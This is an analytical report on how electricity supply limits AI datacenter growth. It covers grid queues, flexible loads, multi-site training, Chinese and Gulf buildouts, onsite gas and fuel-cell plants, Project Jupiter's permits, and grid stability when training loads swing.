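The interconnection queue, the list of datacenters or power plants waiting for permission to connect to the grid, makes the power shortage look far worse than it is. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW of large loads, in a state whose record peak demand was about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues, including Ontiveros, describe 311 GW of those requests as "phantom" datacenter demand. Developers and landowners can request power before they have financing, equipment or a tenant, and a place in the queue is valuable even if they never build.

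Datacenters made up just over 87% of the requests, or about 357 GW. Removing the 311 GW that the firm judges to be phantom requests leaves roughly 46 GW, which is more than half of Texas's record peak demand.

A Texas law, Senate Bill 6, now requires applicants to prove control of their site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept mandatory power cuts in an emergency. Speculative filings have slowed since. The fee is tiny next to the cost of a gigawatt campus, so the proof of site control probably deters more speculative filings than the fee does.

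Queues for power plants also overstate how much will be built. In PJM, about 57 GW of generation has passed its studies and received or signed a connection agreement. But since 2020, developers have dropped about 24 GW of projects with signed agreements, largely because of permitting problems, late equipment and failed financing. More than half of that capacity was gas.

Local politics can also stop a site that has power. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed most datacenter moratoriums because they covered places with few projects. For example, Maine's governor had vetoed a statewide ban that would have affected less than 5 MW. In a November SemiAnalysis report, Ontiveros and several of the same authors called a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas the biggest single risk to the US buildout. They considered 2027 largely safe and 2028 less so.

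### Could datacenters switch off at the peak?

Headroom depends on demand in only a few hours of the year. A datacenter that switched off in those hours wouldn't raise the peak, so the grid could connect it without building a plant for it. A 2025 Duke University study, *Rethinking Load Growth*, estimated that US grids could take about 76 GW of new load if that load cut its annual electricity use by 0.25%. That equals about 22 hours at full power, though operators would make partial cuts over more hours. The study didn't model limits on transmission lines, so the usable total is probably lower. Even half of the 76 GW would cover the US additions SemiAnalysis estimates for 2026 and most of those for 2027 that the grid couldn't otherwise support.

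SemiAnalysis accepts that flexible datacenters could unlock tens of gigawatts, but expects commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow adoption. Utilities seldom face penalties for connecting a customer late, so they have little reason to take risks to connect one early. PJM wants its market to be able to direct flexible loads routinely, instead of having staff call on them in emergencies, but the companies and states involved have struggled to agree on reforms.

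This explains a delay better than a lasting barrier, because datacenter owners have a strong financial reason to accept the deal. SemiAnalysis says a gigawatt can earn an AI company tens of billions of dollars a year. At $20 billion a year, giving up 0.25% of the year would cost $50 million in revenue, while waiting two years for a firm connection would cost $40 billion. The report also says that Meta designs many of its AI datacenters to run 99% of the time, which allows 88 hours of downtime a year. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence*, which Ontiveros co-wrote, suggested that Meta might have to shut down work at one site on the hottest summer days.

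Since July 2026, Texas has let a datacenter connect at its full size, say 150 MW, if ERCOT can order it to cut its draw to 100 MW when transmission lines are congested. The change came too late to make much difference in 2027, but it could shrink the shortfall from 2028, when SemiAnalysis expects more than half of new US datacenters to generate their own power.

Epoch AI's researchers have doubted that power will hold back US AI at all. They argued in late 2025 that electricity is a small enough part of a datacenter's cost for companies to pay for expensive alternatives. SemiAnalysis agrees about the cost. In its June report, it forecasts a shortage of grid power but expects buyers to get around it by generating electricity on site, so AI computing could still grow rapidly. The two groups differ mainly over how difficult it will be to work around the grid's limits.

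### Training one model at several sites

A company that can't get enough power at one site can spread a training run across several, though ten 1 GW sites still need 10 GW in total. In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024) explained why training across sites is difficult and reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning it anyway.

In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different batch of data. Each group calculates how the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, should change. The groups then exchange their results, average them and update every copy before starting the next batch. Every group has to wait for the slowest one, so one chip running 10% slow can slow the entire run by 10%.

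Distance adds delay and makes it harder to provide bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second. Light takes 43.2 milliseconds to travel through fibre from the US east coast to the west coast and back, compared with about one millisecond for sites 100 km apart. Sending a model with 100 trillion parameters of four bytes each, or 400 terabytes, takes 0.64 seconds at 5 petabits per second, which the report considered feasible between campuses in one region. It takes 3.2 seconds at the 1 petabit per second the report assumed between regions.

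Patel and colleagues expected delay to be the lasting problem, since companies can lay more fibre but can't speed up light. In their own example, however, limited bandwidth adds far more time than delay does. Sending the data takes 3.2 seconds, as long as about 74 coast-to-coast round trips. Delay matters most for methods that pass many small messages back and forth.

The usual remedy is to exchange results often within a campus, less often within a region and least often across the country. Between exchanges, the copies of the model drift apart, which can make training less stable. Sites can differ in size if the work is divided to match: a campus with 75,000 GPUs can take three quarters as much data per batch as one with 100,000, so that both finish together. Letting each site update a shared model whenever it is ready avoids the waiting but makes the drift worse. According to the report,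 all the leading models of the time were still trained synchronously.

Google's sites were closer together, which made them easier to link. Three of them, around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska, were about 15 miles apart, and a fourth was about 50 miles away in Lincoln. Eliahou Ontiveros and his co-authors expected these four to form a gigawatt-scale cluster by 2026, and three campuses around Columbus, Ohio, to reach 1 GW by the end of 2025. Google had already trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several datacenters. OpenAI and Microsoft planned to overtake Google by linking much larger campuses across the country. Microsoft's Wisconsin campus alone would eventually be larger than all of Google's Ohio sites combined, but because the campuses were farther apart, the companies would have to exchange results between them less often.

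Companies have since built parts of this. Meta planned its 1 GW Prometheus cluster in Ohio around training on several campuses. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had linked its new AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated fibre network. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* quotes a paper describing single training jobs spread over "multiple datacenters in the same grid". But OpenAI turned to its own Stargate campuses, so a joint national system with Microsoft looks unlikely.

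Training across linked sites may be less urgent than it seemed in 2024. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt single sites first. One large campus also has more than enough compute to train most of the Claude models released in 2026.

### China: power without enough chips

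In March 2024 Patel and colleagues, including Ontiveros, judged countries as potential "AI superpowers" by the cost of their electricity, the security of their fuel supply and how cleanly they could expand generation. They favoured the US for its cheap power and thought high prices and regulation would hold Europe back. They wrote that China was the best country at building new power generation and would probably lead in gigawatt datacenters if it could get the chips, which US export controls restricted.

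That judgement has held up well. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 GW of datacenter capacity in China, compared with 56 GW in the US at the end of 2026. They describe China as largely free of power constraints and say its builders routinely finish 100 MW facilities in under a year. Chinese grid companies plan to invest more than $746 billion between 2026 and 2030.

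In *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia*, Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues (2026) describe Galaxy, a campus in Ulanqab planned for up to 800 MW. Its owner, the wind turbine maker Envision, builds its own wind farms and a dedicated power line to supply it. Envision finished the first 120 MW within a year, at a fifth of US costs, and expects to complete the rest by the end of 2027. Around the campus, nearly 30,000 people were working on 22 datacenter projects. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) raises the question of whether the drought-prone area has enough water.

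Chinese datacenters also get less computing from each gigawatt. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another campus in Ulanqab has 221 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 123,000 H100s, probably from Huawei chips. That is about 560,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, less than half Epoch's figure for OpenAI's Abilene campus. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's flagship site has roughly 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

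The shortage of chips is partly a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over those two years, Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. Together, the 2028 figures give Nvidia about a hundred times Huawei's computing output. Chinese companies partly get around this limit by renting datacenter capacity abroad, and Everlyn and colleagues expect their overseas leases to approach 4 GW by 2029.

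### The Gulf: from megawatts to gigawatts

The 2024 report was much less accurate about how ambitious the Gulf states would be. It forecast that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) would have 330 MW of critical IT power by 2026 and that Saudi Arabia would reach 530 MW within a few years. In May 2025 the US made agreements with both countries, and *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) forecast more than 6 GW of operating capacity in the Middle East by 2030. The region already had cheap energy and plenty of capital, so the main change was access to chips.

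The UAE agreement included a 5 GW campus led by G42, a state-backed AI company, starting with 1 GW. It also allowed imports of 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for US companies. A rack of 72 GB300 chips draws 120–140 kW, so each year's quota would need 0.8 to 1 GW, and filling 5 GW would take at least five years. In Saudi Arabia, the new state company HUMAIN planned 1 GW of AMD and Nvidia systems over five years, but its first order of 18,000 GB300s would use only 30 to 35 MW.

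These projects need both continuing approval from Washington and peace in the region. After the US authorised chip exports to both countries, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called for a fixed time between approval and delivery so that the hardware arrives when the buildings are ready. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) reports that Iran bombed Amazon datacenters in the UAE and Bahrain during its war with the US and Israel. The free part of the 2025 report by Patel and colleagues discusses smuggled chips, misuse and stolen models at length, but not military attack. Their 6 GW forecast predates the bombing, and whether it proves right now depends on whether investors and US cloud companies will put billions of dollars' worth of chips within range of Iranian missiles.

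## Supplying power on site and handling swings in training load

A company that can't get enough power from the grid can build its own plant next to the datacenter, nearly always one that runs on natural gas. Electricity generated on the customer's side of the grid meter is called behind-the-meter power, whether or not the site also has a grid connection. xAI made the approach famous in 2024, when it parked truck-mounted gas turbines and engines outside Colossus 1, its first Memphis datacenter, and had 100,000 GPUs running within four months. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) described how other AI companies were copying xAI.

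### What early power is worth

A power plant for an off-grid datacenter with 1 GW of IT capacity costs about $5 billion, according to Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* They estimate that an AI company can earn up to $100 billion a year per gigawatt by selling access to its models, at a gross margin above 90%, and conclude that the plant pays for itself in 20 days. The arithmetic is right, at about $247 million of gross profit a day, but it attributes the gross profit of the whole business to the power plant.

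In December 2025 Pandey and colleagues put revenue at $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt for a cloud company that rents out the chips. The two figures are compatible, since an AI company that paid $11 billion in rent and earned $100 billion would have a gross margin of 89%. The 90% margin therefore probably already includes the cost of chips and buildings. But it leaves out research costs, and a gigawatt used for training earns nothing directly. A cloud company that bought the $5 billion plant would need five to six months of revenue to cover it, and that revenue also has to pay for the chips.

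A fairer comparison counts only the income that the plant brings forward. At the cloud company's rates, opening a gigawatt six months early earns an extra $5–6 billion, roughly what the plant costs. After other expenses, six months probably wouldn't justify the plant, but two years, worth $20–24 billion, probably would. So even at the lower revenue figure, onsite gas is probably worth building where the grid is years late.

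### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to drive a generator. Industrial turbines work the same way, but manufacturers design them for use on the ground, with simpler parts and lower temperatures. Piston engines resemble very large car engines. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction without burning it, so they emit carbon dioxide but very little of the pollution that causes smog. Pandey and colleagues gave these figures at the end of 2025:

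| Equipment | Size of one unit | Cost per kW | Lead time | Cold start to full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 5–10 minutes |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | About 20 minutes |
| Piston engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | About 10 minutes |
| Fuel cell (Bloom Energy) | 0.325 MW | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks to install | Not advertised |

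The $5 billion estimate falls between the costs these prices imply for two campuses. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has 2.3 GW of piston engines for 1.4 GW of IT capacity, or $2.8–3.3 billion per gigawatt of IT. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico plans 2.45 GW of fuel cells for 1.3 GW of IT, or $5.7–7.5 billion per gigawatt.

Utilities prefer combined-cycle plants, which use a turbine's exhaust heat to drive a second, steam-powered turbine. These plants can turn more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity but take about two years to build once the turbine arrives. Datacenter developers mostly buy whatever equipment they can get soonest. At one plant for Meta in Ohio, the energy company Williams combined 15 turbines of three models with 15 piston engines.

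By September 2026 turbine makers had largely sold out, with the first free slots after 2030, and orders had shifted towards piston engines. Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with datacenter orders of several hundred megawatts each, up from 12 a year earlier. INNIO, which makes the engines at Shackelford, plans to raise its annual output from 3.5 GW in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. The disadvantage of engines is that a large plant has many of them to maintain. A 2 GW plant needs 400 engines of 5 MW, and if each needs a minor service every 2,000 hours, mechanics have to do about 34 services a week.

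### Spare machines, bridges and islands

The US grid is available about 99.93% of the time, or roughly six hours of outages a year. An off-grid plant can match that only with spare machines. Pandey and colleagues compare two ways to supply a datacenter that needs 200 MW in total.

- **Engines:** 26 units of 11 MW make 286 MW. Normally 23 run at about 80% of their rating and three stand by. If one fails, the other 22 can produce the same power at about 83%.
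- **Turbines:** nine units of 30 MW make 270 MW. Normally seven run at about 95%, where they use fuel most efficiently. If one fails, an eighth starts, and the ninth stays in reserve for maintenance.

The turbine plant needs less spare capacity, but it cannot carry the full load immediately after a turbine fails. The six still running can produce only 180 MW, so the datacenter must draw 20 MW from batteries or cut its load for the five to ten minutes that the eighth takes to start. The engine plant could lose four running units before it had to do either. Backup is harder with very large turbines, because a 400 MW turbine needs another 400 MW turbine as its spare.

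The number of spares an operator buys also depends on how long the site will be off the grid. Colossus 1 and OpenAI's campus in Abilene used onsite generation as bridge power, which lets a datacenter open before its grid connection is ready. Both began as training sites, and training tolerates interruptions, so the operators could buy fewer spares. Once a site is connected to the grid, its turbines can become the backup supply, which favours turbines that start quickly.

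A permanent island never connects to the grid, so its reliability depends entirely on its own equipment. SemiAnalysis reported in June 2026 that Meta had designed an Ohio campus this way. Most operators still plan to connect eventually, but SemiAnalysis argues that islands have become more affordable because some AI companies, including Meta, now accept availability as low as 99%.

Many sites fall in between. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW datacenter with 1,200 MW of its own generation and permission to import 250 MW. It can run without the grid, but if all its own generation fails, it must shed 750 MW of load. Press reports may call this site, a bridge and an island all "behind-the-meter", although the three make very different demands on the grid.

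### 75 GW of orders, 3 GW running

Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for behind-the-meter AI datacenters, about 20 GW of it placed in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Against this, they expect about 3 GW of US datacenter capacity to run on such power by the end of 2026. (Elsewhere in the same report they describe the 3 GW as already running.)

The 75 GW of orders is probably nameplate capacity, as equipment orders normally are, while the 3 GW that should be running by the end of the year is IT capacity. Shackelford has 1.64 GW of engines for each gigawatt of IT capacity. At that ratio, the orders would support about 46 GW of IT capacity, which is 15 times the 3 GW rather than 25 times.

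Outsiders can check only part of the total. The large projects that Holbrook and colleagues name, including more than 5 GW for Microsoft and nearly 3 GW for Google, add up to about 16 GW. The rest is in the firm's paid dataset. An order is also weaker evidence than a working plant. Holbrook and colleagues describe speculators who pay deposits on turbines without a datacenter to power, and a resale market supplied partly by failed projects. They say they count only orders tied to specific AI projects, which excludes pure speculators but not projects that will fail later.

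Financing is the first obstacle. Lenders want a long contract with a tenant, tenants want a credible completion date, and developers can't offer one until they have paid deposits on equipment. Permits or fuel can still stop a project that has the contract, the date and the deposits. One Texas developer got a permit for 560 MW of fuel cells in under a month for a $900 fee, so the permit is weak evidence that anyone will build the plant. Another campus, Nexus Hubbard, applied for a permit to run 5,230 MW of generation but has contracted enough gas for only about 750 MW.

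### Project Jupiter

Oracle is building Project Jupiter for OpenAI in southern New Mexico, and the project's difficulties began with its air permit. US regulators classify a plant by its "potential to emit", which is how many tons of each pollutant it would release in a year of running at full output. A plant of simple gas turbines faces a much longer review if that figure exceeds 250 tons for any pollutant. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a plant that emits 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, which would reach 250 tons at only 259 MW.

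Jupiter needed far more power than that, so in November 2025 its developers applied for two separate turbine plants, each with an emissions limit just under 250 tons a year. The eastern plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the developers offered to cap it at 248.9. Under that cap, the plant could have generated less than half of its potential electricity, if emissions rise in line with output. The state's Environment Department objected that it couldn't enforce limits so close to the threshold, and the developers lowered both limits to 245 tons.

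The department received more than 7,000 public comments and, as States Newsroom reported, postponed its decision from April to July to hold a hearing. The developers withdrew both applications on 27 April and switched to fuel cells, which they expected to emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. At the prices above, fuel cells would cost $2.5–5.6 billion more than turbines. The extra cost equals two to five months of rental revenue for a site this size, so the switch made sense if it saved at least that much time.

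It hasn't clearly saved any. Fuel cells still release carbon dioxide, and D'Ammassa (2026) reported projected greenhouse gas emissions of 10.1 million tons a year in *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*. New Energy Economy, an environmental group, then petitioned the New Mexico Supreme Court. According to Searchlight New Mexico, the group complained that the hearing officer had sped up the schedule and refused its requests for evidence. Salas (2026) reported in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* that the court paused the case on 23 August and unanimously lifted the pause on 17 September.

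In October, Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported that state staff had noticed that some pollutant estimates doubled in new modelling. A day later, Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%* announced another redesign. The state had until 23 November to decide. Gentin's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reported that the state and the developers jointly asked in early November to delay the hearing, which made a decision by that date unlikely. It was the first time the developers had wanted more time, and their completed buildings still had no power.

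The gas is late too. The pipeline company, Transwestern, was due to start deliveries on 15 August 2026 but had no approved route by then, and moved the date to 1 February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues thought even that was optimistic, because federal regulators had never approved a comparable pipeline so fast. They estimated that gas would arrive in April or May 2027 and that the plant would reach full output in mid-2028. Gentin (2026) reported in *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* that Oracle has considered trucking in gas. Trucks could help with the pipeline delay but not with the permit, and construction of the power plant hadn't begun as of mid-October.

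At $10–12 billion in revenue per gigawatt a year, each month of delay costs the 1.3 GW campus $1.1–1.3 billion. This gives companies a reason to pay for onsite plants, but it also makes permitting mistakes very expensive.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI got its power faster by running turbines before it had permits for them. In June 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights group NAACP, gave notice that it would sue over unpermitted turbines in Memphis, which it said were adding to the city's smog. xAI replied that its temporary units complied with all applicable laws. Shelby County, which includes Memphis, later issued a permit for some of them.

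For Colossus 2, xAI put the datacenter in Memphis and the power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi let the turbines run without an air permit for up to 12 months as "temporary" equipment, and in March 2026 its Permit Board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. Opponents are challenging the temporary exemption in federal court, and they have a serious argument. Holbrook and colleagues note that the federal exemption for portable engines covers piston engines but not turbines of this size, and that the US Environmental Protection Agency confirmed this in January 2026. Mississippi relied on a state rule instead. If the court rejects that rule, other developers will find it harder to get power as quickly as xAI did by running turbines before they have an air permit.

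### Swings in training load

The chips in a training run start and stop work together, so a datacenter's power draw can rise or fall by many megawatts in a fraction of a second. In *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025) explain that power peaks while the chips calculate and drops while they exchange results or save a copy of the model. If the network stalls, the chips may sit idle for a few seconds. When a large run ends with no other job waiting, power demand can fall sharply. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3 on a cluster of 24,000 H100s with only about 30 MW of IT capacity.

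Ordinary cloud datacenters avoid this because thousands of customers run unrelated jobs, and the peaks and dips in their power use mostly cancel out. A Google chart shows power fluctuations of about 1.5 MW at a cloud datacenter and 15 MW at an AI one. The authors describe this as a 15-fold difference, but it is tenfold.

Power plants can't follow such changes. Gas and coal plants typically adjust their output by 5–50 MW a minute, so even a fast one would need six minutes to respond to a 300 MW drop. In the meantime, the grid relies on the inertia of its generators, whose heavy spinning parts speed up or slow down slightly as they absorb or release energy. A site disconnected from the grid has only its own generators to share the strain, instead of the thousands on a big grid. At Colossus 1, the load fluctuated by 10–20 MW several times a second, which twisted the turbines' shafts and shortened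 their lives. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth the load.

Swings in load can also cause a site to violate its emissions permit, because modern gas turbines burn cleanly only above about half of their rated output and a sudden drop in load can sharply raise their emissions. Fuel cells don't have this problem, but they have no spinning parts and therefore no inertia. Bloom pairs them with supercapacitors, which store a small amount of energy and release it almost instantly. From industry contacts, Holbrook and colleagues infer that Project Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the largest precedent is 58 MW.

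### When datacenters disconnect together

Many datacenters leaving the grid at once is a separate danger, whether or not they are training models. If a tree or squirrel causes a short circuit on a power line, voltage dips across the region until a breaker isolates the fault, and datacenters switch to their batteries. The breaker may then reconnect and trip several times. After repeated dips, many battery systems stay disconnected from the grid and start the backup generators. The servers keep running, but the grid suddenly has far more generation than demand, which raises its voltage and frequency. A load's ability to stay connected during such a dip is called ride-through.

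In July 2024 a faulty transmission line in Virginia caused 1.5 GW of datacenters to disconnect, but the local utility, Dominion Energy, avoided a major outage. The same loss would disturb Texas more, because Texas has a much smaller grid with few outside connections, while Virginia belongs to the grid that covers the eastern half of the country.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues draw on two studies presented at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, in May 2025. Yunzhi Cheng modelled a fault on a high-voltage line in West Texas on a hot summer afternoon and on a mild sunny day, each with two levels of ride-through, the ability of datacenters to stay connected when voltage dips. At least 1.5 GW of datacenters disconnected in every case, and in the worst case all 2.5 GW in West Texas did. Better ride-through helped little, probably because Cheng assumed the better-equipped sites could tolerate only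 20 milliseconds of low voltage, while these dips last from 30 milliseconds to 5 seconds.

Luis Hinojosa calculated that the Texas grid could lose up to 2.6 GW of load before frequency rose past 60.4 hertz, ERCOT's danger level. For West Texas alone, the limit was 2.0 GW. Cheng's worst case is just below the statewide limit, but all of that load is in West Texas, so it exceeds the regional limit by a quarter. The authors expected West Texas datacenters to grow past 10 GW, which would increase the risk unless ride-through improved.

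They also write that this scenario had "already happened" in Spain and Portugal, where the grid collapsed on 28 April 2025. That overstates the similarity, because Spain lost 2.2 GW of generation, whereas Texas would lose demand, which has the opposite effect on frequency. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, later traced the collapse to rising voltage. Power plants disconnected to protect their equipment, which raised the voltage further and made more plants disconnect. Losing datacenters can also raise voltage, so the comparison is a useful warning about cascades, but it isn't evidence that datacenters have caused a blackout or that losing 2.2 GW of them would.

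### Batteries, flywheels and dummy work

Software is the cheapest remedy to install. Engineers can make idle chips do pointless calculations to keep power draw level, and Meta has added a setting for this called "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup". Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that these calculations would waste tens of millions of dollars of electricity a year at a gigawatt site. At the $0.083 per kilowatt-hour used in the firm's H100 example, a gigawatt running all year costs $727 million, so $50 million would be about 7% of the bill. The calculations don't help a datacenter stay connected during a voltage dip.

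Flywheels are heavy wheels that store energy by spinning. They can supply or absorb power for 5–30 seconds, long enough to smooth most training swings. Synchronous condensers are large spinning machines that steady the voltage and add inertia, also for seconds. In Cheng's set-up, equipping a 1 GW datacenter with synchronous condensers would cost only $10–20 million, but his model still showed a loss of 1.3–1.9 GW. That is just under West Texas's 2.0 GW limit and would leave almost no room for growth.

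Batteries address both problems. They react within milliseconds and can run for hours, and Tesla proposes using them to protect the grid as well as the servers. If a datacenter switched away from the grid, the battery would start charging, keeping demand on the grid about the same. At the 2024 prices the authors cite, two hours of storage for a gigawatt would cost $380–800 million, about 40 times as much as the condensers. A gigawatt datacenter with its own power plant costs $20 billion or more before chips, so the storage would cost at most 4% of that.

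On an islanded site, however, batteries may not supply enough current during a short circuit to trip an ordinary breaker, which detects the fault by the surge in current. Engines and turbines deliver five to ten times their normal current into a fault, but the electronics in batteries and fuel cells limit them to about 1.2–2 times. An islanded site without engines or turbines therefore needs synchronous condensers or different protection.

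Crusoe, a datacenter developer, and Redwood Materials, a battery recycler, have tested a site in Nevada that runs on 12 MW of solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, or about 70 hours of outages a year. That would satisfy the AI companies that accept 99%, but the site is about a hundredth the size of Project Jupiter's IT load.

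Gas plants increasingly include batteries too. Liberty Energy, which builds power plants for datacenters, said in July 2026 that its datacenter customers were buying on average 1 MW of batteries for every 2 MW of gas generation. New ride-through rules may add to that demand, though Holbrook and colleagues warn that the rules could hurt some large makers of electrical equipment. A permanent island has no connection to the public grid, so the rules matter most for grid-connected datacenters and bridge sites that connect later.
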